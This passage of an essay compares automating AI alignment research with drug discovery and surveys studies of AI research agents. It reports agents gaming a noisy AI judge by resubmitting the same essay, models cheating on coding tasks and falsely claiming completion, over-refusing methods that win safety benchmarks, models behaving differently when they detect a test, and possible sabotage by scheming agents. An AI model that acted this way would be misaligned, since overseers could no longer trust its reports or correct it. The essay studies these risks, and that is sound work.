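The August study also provides the best evidence that speed can't compensate for a poor test. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model, but gave the agents only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2 percent and −12 percent, meaning the model got worse on the second.

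The researchers then ran a larger version for jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and tested 453 of them. On the teams' own benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69, 24 and 79 percent of the gap. But when the researchers tried each team's winning method on the tests it had not been optimised for, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

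These agents had high throughput and found methods that scored well on the measure they had, but that measure was too narrow. Each benchmark presumably rewarded some general resistance to jailbreaks along with tricks specific to its own prompts, and the agents mostly found the tricks. The main experiments avoided much of this overfitting by requiring progress on several different benchmarks at once. Less correlated tests help in the same way in Scannell and Bosley's decision model.

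The agents also found methods that scored well but made the model less useful, much as large, greasy compounds bind tightly but make bad drugs. The easiest way to do well on a test of refusing harmful requests is to refuse nearly everything. In two of the jailbreak teams, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 and 95 percent of the gap, compared with 29 and 43 percent for methods that didn't. One of the models answered only 6 percent of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and set up a check in advance so these methods could not win, but the check would not have caught a side effect that nobody had thought of.

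Scores also became less informative near the top. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking, including the winner, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
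| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones well, but were little help in identifying the safest of the better methods. Choosing the method with the highest benchmark score over an average one barely improved audit results. This suggests that the correlation between test and outcome may weaken at the highest scores, a possibility the decision model doesn't allow for. With only four methods for each failure, though, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the gains stopped or only slowed.

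### Can volume make up for weak research taste?

A common objection to automated research is that AI models lack what researchers call "taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work before anyone has tested them. In its April announcement, Anthropic suggests that volume might compensate, because agents running many cheap experiments could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found by thinking. Wen and colleagues likewise ask whether agents need taste or just a diverse set of ideas.

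Their study gives this some support. The agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so human taste was imperfect too. Asking Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse than letting the agents adjust as results came in, partly because many ideas that sounded principled were ineffective. When a test takes a few hours and measures the right thing, it makes sense to run it rather than argue about which idea is more promising.

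The decision model shows when this should work. Suppose a researcher tests four ideas and a team of agents tests 150, and both pick the idea with the highest benchmark score. If both start with equally good ideas, the agents' advantage is

ρ × (2.65 − 1.03) = 1.62ρ

where ρ is the benchmark's predictive validity and the advantage is in standard deviations of true quality. Now suppose the researcher has good taste, so that the four ideas are on average one standard deviation better than the agents' ideas.

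| Predictive validity | Agents' gain from volume | Researcher's gain from taste | Better final idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Agents |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Researcher |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Researcher |

This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real size of either advantage, but it shows that volume can replace taste if the benchmark is good enough, and that taste matters more as the benchmark gets worse. In the April study, the agents' goal was to raise the PGR on one task, and the test measured almost exactly that. Nobody knows how valid the test is for the larger goal of supervising AI systems smarter than people.

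Anthropic seems to accept much of this. It concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from coming up with ideas to evaluating them. Wen and colleagues specifically mention designing better tests, which is much the same advice Scannell gives drug companies.

Running more experiments also can't replace taste in choosing problems, just as screening more compounds can't make up for the wrong target. People chose the problems and benchmarks in both Anthropic studies, so neither study tests whether agents choose problems well. For the April study, the researchers deliberately picked a problem that was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single, objective score. For the August study, they chose the ten failures and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a possible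 division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

### Can agents tell which research is worth doing?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on alignment. It tests whether AI models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference about 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

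Even the 60 percent may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The paper shows results for 19 models, and if all of them guessed independently, the best would score about 60 percent on average. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it spent more effort on reasoning, and by as much when it scored one proposal at a time. So it probably has some ability to judge proposals, though not much. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

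The human figure also needs some caution. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models could not, and that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures only whether models share researchers' preferences, which could be poor predictors of what works.

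*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this last problem by attempting every proposed experiment, whereas drug companies can't test all the compounds they reject. Six recent models each read seven new papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper, and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

In 38 percent of cases, the experiment an agent ranked first was also the one AI auditors valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the agents' rankings weren't clearly better than always choosing the experiment they wrote down first. The difference was 3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highest.

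The agents were better at producing good experiments than at choosing among them. Kanke's AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious, and only about 5 percent of all the completed experiments opened a new direction. Proposing and running five experiments cost $15 to $24 on average, so a laboratory could afford to run them all and would have little need to rank them. Choosing between large projects would be harder. All the ratings came from AI models, including two of the models being tested, and there was no comparison with people.

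### Agents with an open question

Agents have done worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and separate funds for computing. The original researchers graded the resulting papers as if reviewing for a leading conference and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

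The agents did all the engineering without help and started with ideas much like those of the original researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that, even though AI reviewers never recommended accepting the papers. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

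Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Newer models may also do better. But the failures were mostly errors of judgment, such as not recognising that a result was too weak or that an approach had stopped working. AstraZeneca's research teams similarly advanced compounds on minimal evidence, though their managers rewarded them for doing so.

The research organisation Arcadia Impact saw both good and bad judgment in its own experiments. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, its researchers describe asking four to six Claude agents to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) that would survive further training. The agents reached the top score almost at once, then devised harder tests without being told to and used them to find a method that worked. New agents did much the same when the researchers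 repeated the experiment. This is encouraging because replacing an easy test or drug screen with a more demanding one takes the kind of judgment that Scannell thinks the drug industry lacked.

In another run, the agents had to collect evidence for an essay, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the essay had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher score. When the researchers told them to do proper research instead, they mostly went back to pursuing the score. Arcadia Impact attributes the agents' good work in the backdoor run to having no score left to raise. That may be right, but it is based on very few runs, and the two tasks were very different.

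None of these agents chose the problem they worked on. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions within a research area that people had set in one or two sentences. It produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated them roughly good enough for a specialist workshop but not for a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. The study concludes that such agents now most need to improve at forming questions that matter.

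There doesn't seem to be any study in which agents chose an alignment problem and researchers then checked whether solving it made deployed models safer. AI companies may not be letting agents make that choice yet. According to Kanke, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed four leading AI companies in early 2026 and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

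## Where does the comparison with alignment research break down?

The comparison breaks down most clearly over the size of the fall in productivity. Much of the hundredfold fall in drug discovery came from costs that alignment researchers don't have, so nobody can use Eroom's law to predict how much they will gain from faster experiments. Alignment researchers can also experiment more quickly than drug researchers, and their AI agents may learn to choose problems, which screening robots never could. Other differences make alignment harder: some of its most important claims have no final test before deployment, AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and the same agents speed up the development of more capable AI. These contrasts are mostly inferences, since the alignment papers discuss their own field.

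### Costs that alignment researchers don't have

A new drug has to compete with cheap generics that work as well as they ever did. Alignment methods rarely compete like this, because a company can often combine a new training method with an old one. An old method may also stop working as models become more capable, much as an antibiotic stops working once bacteria become resistant. So new methods should stay in demand, but old methods won't stay useful for as long as old drugs do.

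Drug regulation and patient trials have no close counterpart in alignment research either. An agent can test a training method in half an hour, while a Phase 3 trial can take years. Nearly all of the decline in drugs per dollar came from higher spending on each drug that entered trials, so an equally large decline in alignment research would need a different cause.

The comparison does hold in one respect, because a poor test limits what any number of experiments can achieve, whether the candidates are compounds or training methods. But we can't use the drug industry's record to estimate how large this effect would be in alignment, because nobody knows what share of alignment ideas work or how valid the benchmarks are.

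### No final test for some claims

Human trials are expensive, but they expose many of the mistakes drug companies make earlier in development. They also made Eroom's law visible, because each failure added to spending without adding an approval. If regulators had approved every compound that did well in the laboratory, the industry's measured productivity might have risen sharply.

Alignment researchers can check some of their claims in a similar way. If a model flatters its users, the company can see this in real conversations and retrain it. But nobody can safely test whether a much more capable model would do serious harm if it had the chance, because the test would have to give it that chance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests,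 experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and then judge how much the results reveal about the more capable model.

Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", a task with no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic mistakes. Other sciences involve such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers might correct such a mistake only after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

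They also expect AI-written research to contain errors that are harder to catch than human ones. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which weeds out the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) might give a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

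Reviewers will also have far too much to read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. Much of the agents' output would be routine and could go unread, but people would depend on other AI systems to pick out what matters.

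There is good evidence that agents produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task 29 percent of the time. But researchers caught these cases, so the tests don't measure how many errors would get past a careful reviewer.

Some researchers think people will know that AI-written research is unreliable and give it less weight, so that millions of papers might be worth only as much as thousands of human ones. Few people would then be badly misled, but alignment research would resemble drug discovery, with an enormous increase in volume and a much smaller increase in useful results. Another reply, from engineers who test physical systems such as vehicles, is that they can measure how many of the relevant situations a set of tests covers, which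 makes part of the fuzzy judgement checkable. This works less well if an AI model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

### Ten studies with the same flaw

A company deciding whether a model is safe will usually rely on many studies, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will treat overlapping evidence as independent. They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If all ten are based on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

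A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, before any tests, a model has a 50 percent chance of being a schemer. A safe model passes every test, while a schemer passes each test half the time. If the results are independent and the model passes ten tests, then

chance of scheming = 0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.1 percent

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that a schemer passes every test if it is false. The probability that a schemer passes all ten is then 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, so

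chance of scheming = 0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9 percent

The risk is about 9 percent, roughly 90 times as high as it looked. Running a hundred tests instead of ten would leave it about the same, because the extra tests depend on the same assumption. Adding one test that doesn't depend on that assumption would help more.

Drug companies have the same trouble with overlapping laboratory tests, but a human trial eventually gives them a different kind of evidence. Alignment researchers may not get that evidence in time. Using agents could also increase the overlap, since many would be copies of one model with the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. Safety engineers in other fields map which evidence depends on which assumptions, though this only helps with the assumptions they have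 noticed.

### Better experiments than biologists can run

Alignment researchers have some advantages over drug companies. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith compares their experiments with those in biology, neuroscience and physics. Alignment researchers can run many experiments at computer speed and study a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They can also copy a model, train one copy and compare it with the other, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same time.

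Agents benefit from this speed because they revise their ideas after each result. Their work is closer to James Black's step-by-step improvement of compounds than to screening a fixed library. With a good test, they can find methods that nobody would have put in a library at the start.

The same ability becomes a problem when the test is poor. A compound in a library can't change to exploit a flaw in an assay, so a flawed screen favours only the compounds that happen to benefit from the flaw. An agent that sees its score after every attempt can find a flaw in its test and keep exploiting it. Agents in both of Anthropic's studies found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

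### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a compound binds to a protein in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Lermen cites Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview, which mentioned being tested in only about 1 percent of transcripts, although its internal activity suggested that it had recognised the test in 29 percent. When researchers suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved modestly more often, so the original results probably made it look somewhat safer than it was.

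If more capable models get better at recognising tests, a benchmark's predictive validity could fall without any change to the benchmark. But the researchers discovered the problem with Mythos Preview because they could measure and alter its internal activity. Drug researchers rarely have such a direct way to find out why a test is misleading.

The agents doing the research could be untrustworthy too. Carlsmith warns that a scheming agent might sabotage its experiments or hold back its best ideas, which no screening robot would do. People would need much stricter checks on such an agent's work. Bowkis and colleagues leave scheming research agents out of their analysis and argue that errors by agents that aren't scheming are already dangerous.

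### Volume works when checking is reliable

AI's recent results in mathematics show how well high throughput can work with a reliable test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases.

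So the model made no progress on about 91 percent of the problems, which is close to the failure rate of drugs in human trials. Mathematicians can tolerate this because failures are cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, and a single Phase 2 drug trial can easily cost more.

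Failures also do little harm if a computer can reject wrong proofs. About 45 percent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If 372 of 4,000 attempts are correct and the model presents all of them as correct, a perfect checker accepts only the 372. A reader who accepts every correct proof and one in ten wrong ones also accepts about 363 wrong proofs, so almost half of the proofs the reader accepts are wrong. If the problems were harder and only 37 attempts were correct, more than 90 percent of the proofs the reader accepted would be wrong, but the checker would still accept only correct ones.

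OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after publishing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. This is a small example of the shared errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. None of the three had Lean code. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal in advanced mathematics.

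Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that omits the requirement that the numbers be positive is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a valid statement, though nobody can prove it. A different mistake might make a theorem much easier to prove than the real one.

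Xena adds that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't contain the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, and in some cases the code proves an intermediate result. A person who knows Lean can usually spot a mismatch quickly, but this is harder when the standard library lacks the necessary definitions. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 extra lines of code in one attempt.

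Alignment researchers would have a much harder time than mathematicians writing down what they want to prove. Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Hodge conjecture, even if it takes thousands of lines to write in Lean, but alignment researchers have no agreed definition of an honest or aligned model to translate into Lean.

Mathematicians had also spent decades working out which problems were worth solving, so the release provides little evidence that AI can choose problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson disagrees. He knows of no direct practical uses for the results yet, but expects some once people understand the ideas behind them. Even here, much of the benefit may have to wait for that understanding.

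### From checkable work to the rest

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is checkable enough for agents to do it well. In an April 2025 essay, he divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. They evaluate "number go up" research by whether a score improved, "normal science" by experiments or formal proofs, and "conceptual research" only by thinking and arguing about it. He argues that much of alignment research is normal science, such as testing whether an auditing method can find a goal that researchers have hidden in a model. Conceptual alignment research includes working out what could go wrong with AI systems that don't exist yet.

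He proposes automating the checkable work first, then using it to help with the rest. Agents could run many experiments on methods for supervising research that people can't judge directly. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results using the model and a given supervision method. If they can, the method may also help people supervise conceptual research.

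Alignment research has a more promising route to better evaluation methods than the drug industry had, because faster alignment experiments could directly improve those methods. Faster compound screening did little to produce better models of Alzheimer's disease. Carlsmith thinks researchers may need few conceptual breakthroughs to build AI that does conceptual research well, just as they wouldn't need breakthroughs in physics to build an AI physicist.

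The last step is the weak point, because a supervision method that works in string theory, where experts know the answer, might fail on a question where nobody does. Bowkis and colleagues call this a generalisation problem. Researchers can't measure how well an agent's skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate its performance on that task. Bowkis and colleagues still propose experiments much like Carlsmith's, so they seem to disagree with Carlsmith about how likely the approach is to work, not about whether to try it.

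### Can AI learn what to work on?

Screening robots became faster for decades without getting better at choosing targets. AI agents might improve at both, but Africa (2026) doubts this will happen soon. He wrote his forecast, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, in March 2026 to help his team decide what to work on and fund. It divides alignment research into four kinds of work.

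| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified tasks | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Continued progress, probably slower in theory |
| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold improvement, but no step change within 18 months |
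| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks a lack of formalisation is holding back most of the research agendas he looked at, three of which explicitly lacked precise questions. An agent can suggest 20 possible definitions, but a person still has to decide which one captures the original concern. He concludes that people with good judgment become more valuable as experiments become cheaper, and that funders should stop paying mainly for the ability to run experiments.

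He appears to have underestimated progress in mathematics. He tentatively expected well-defined mathematical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind machine-learning experiments, and so to be almost fully automated in 2027 or later. Seven months after he wrote this, OpenAI released its results on hundreds of open problems, many of which presumably required new proof strategies. These results are only weak evidence about his forecast for judgment, which runs until September 2027, because people chose the problems and could check the proofs.

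Leaders of AI companies expect much more automation. Lermen quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicting a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI research and development will need no human involvement by the end of that year. Such a system would have to choose its own research directions. These forecasts don't strictly contradict Africa's, since judgment could remain hard to automate for 18 months, and AI could then improve at it quickly. Both sides also have reasons to favour their own view, since the companies sell AI models and Africa describes strategic judgment as his own team's main job.

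Optimists argue that training on a widening range of checkable tasks will produce general ability, which will then improve judgment as well. Bowkis and colleagues attribute a version of this idea to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Models already write well even though good writing has no formal definition, which appears to support the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily recognise good writing, so developers can train models on human feedback. People are much worse at recognising a good research direction, so their feedback would teach a model to propose directions that sound good.

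Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, raises a similar doubt about the mathematics results. He writes that they could be a step towards general intelligence, or could come from clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify. OpenAI had not released enough detail for him to tell which.

There is a little direct evidence that judgment improves with general ability, since Claude Fable 5 did better on the *TASTE* test when it spent more effort on reasoning. Africa also allows that taste might be "quite searchable", in which case an AI system could reason through many possibilities to reach the judgments people reach by intuition. He thinks better ways to check alignment claims are the development most likely to speed up formalisation and strategic work, but admits that his quantitative evidence on formalisation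 is thin.

A better test of judgment would use research projects that people finished after a model's training cutoff. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from halfway through a project, ask it what to do next, and compare its choice with what eventually worked. Bowkis and colleagues propose something close to this. Drug researchers do the same kind of thing when they check a new toxicity test against drugs whose effects they already know. This test of judgment would be biased towards directions that people pursued, since nobody knows how the abandoned ones would have turned out.

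### Faster alignment, but also faster AI

Faster drug screening doesn't usually make a disease harder to treat. In AI, the agents that speed up alignment research can also speed up capability research, which makes models more powerful and gives alignment researchers harder problems. Lermen argues that automation will favour capability research because capability gains are easier to score. For example, the best models solved about 20 percent of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and more than 85 percent by early 2026. Developers can use scores like this directly in training. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score.

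He also argues that a model can't fake high performance but can pretend to be aligned. The first claim is too strong, because models often try to cheat on coding tests. But a company soon notices if a model's software doesn't work, and it might not notice a hidden goal until much later.

The relative speed of the two kinds of research matters more than the speed of either. Suppose that, at today's pace, a company will build a dangerous level of capability in ten years and needs six years of alignment research to make it safe. If agents make capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, then

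alignment research done in time = 10 years × (3 / 10) = 3 years' worth

Alignment researchers would finish only half the work they needed to, despite tripling their output. Without agents, they would have finished with four years to spare. These numbers are invented, but a real gain in productivity could leave the company less safe in this way.

The gap may be smaller than Lermen fears. Anthropic's agents improved scores on ten alignment failures, so some alignment work has usable, if narrow, metrics. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments. He also expects AI companies to work hard on evaluating research that is difficult to check, because they want to automate fields such as biology. However, they might solve that problem too late to help with alignment. Carlsmith therefore thinks it is also very important to limit the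 pace of capability research. Medicine has no real equivalent, because researchers can't postpone a disease while they look for a treatment.
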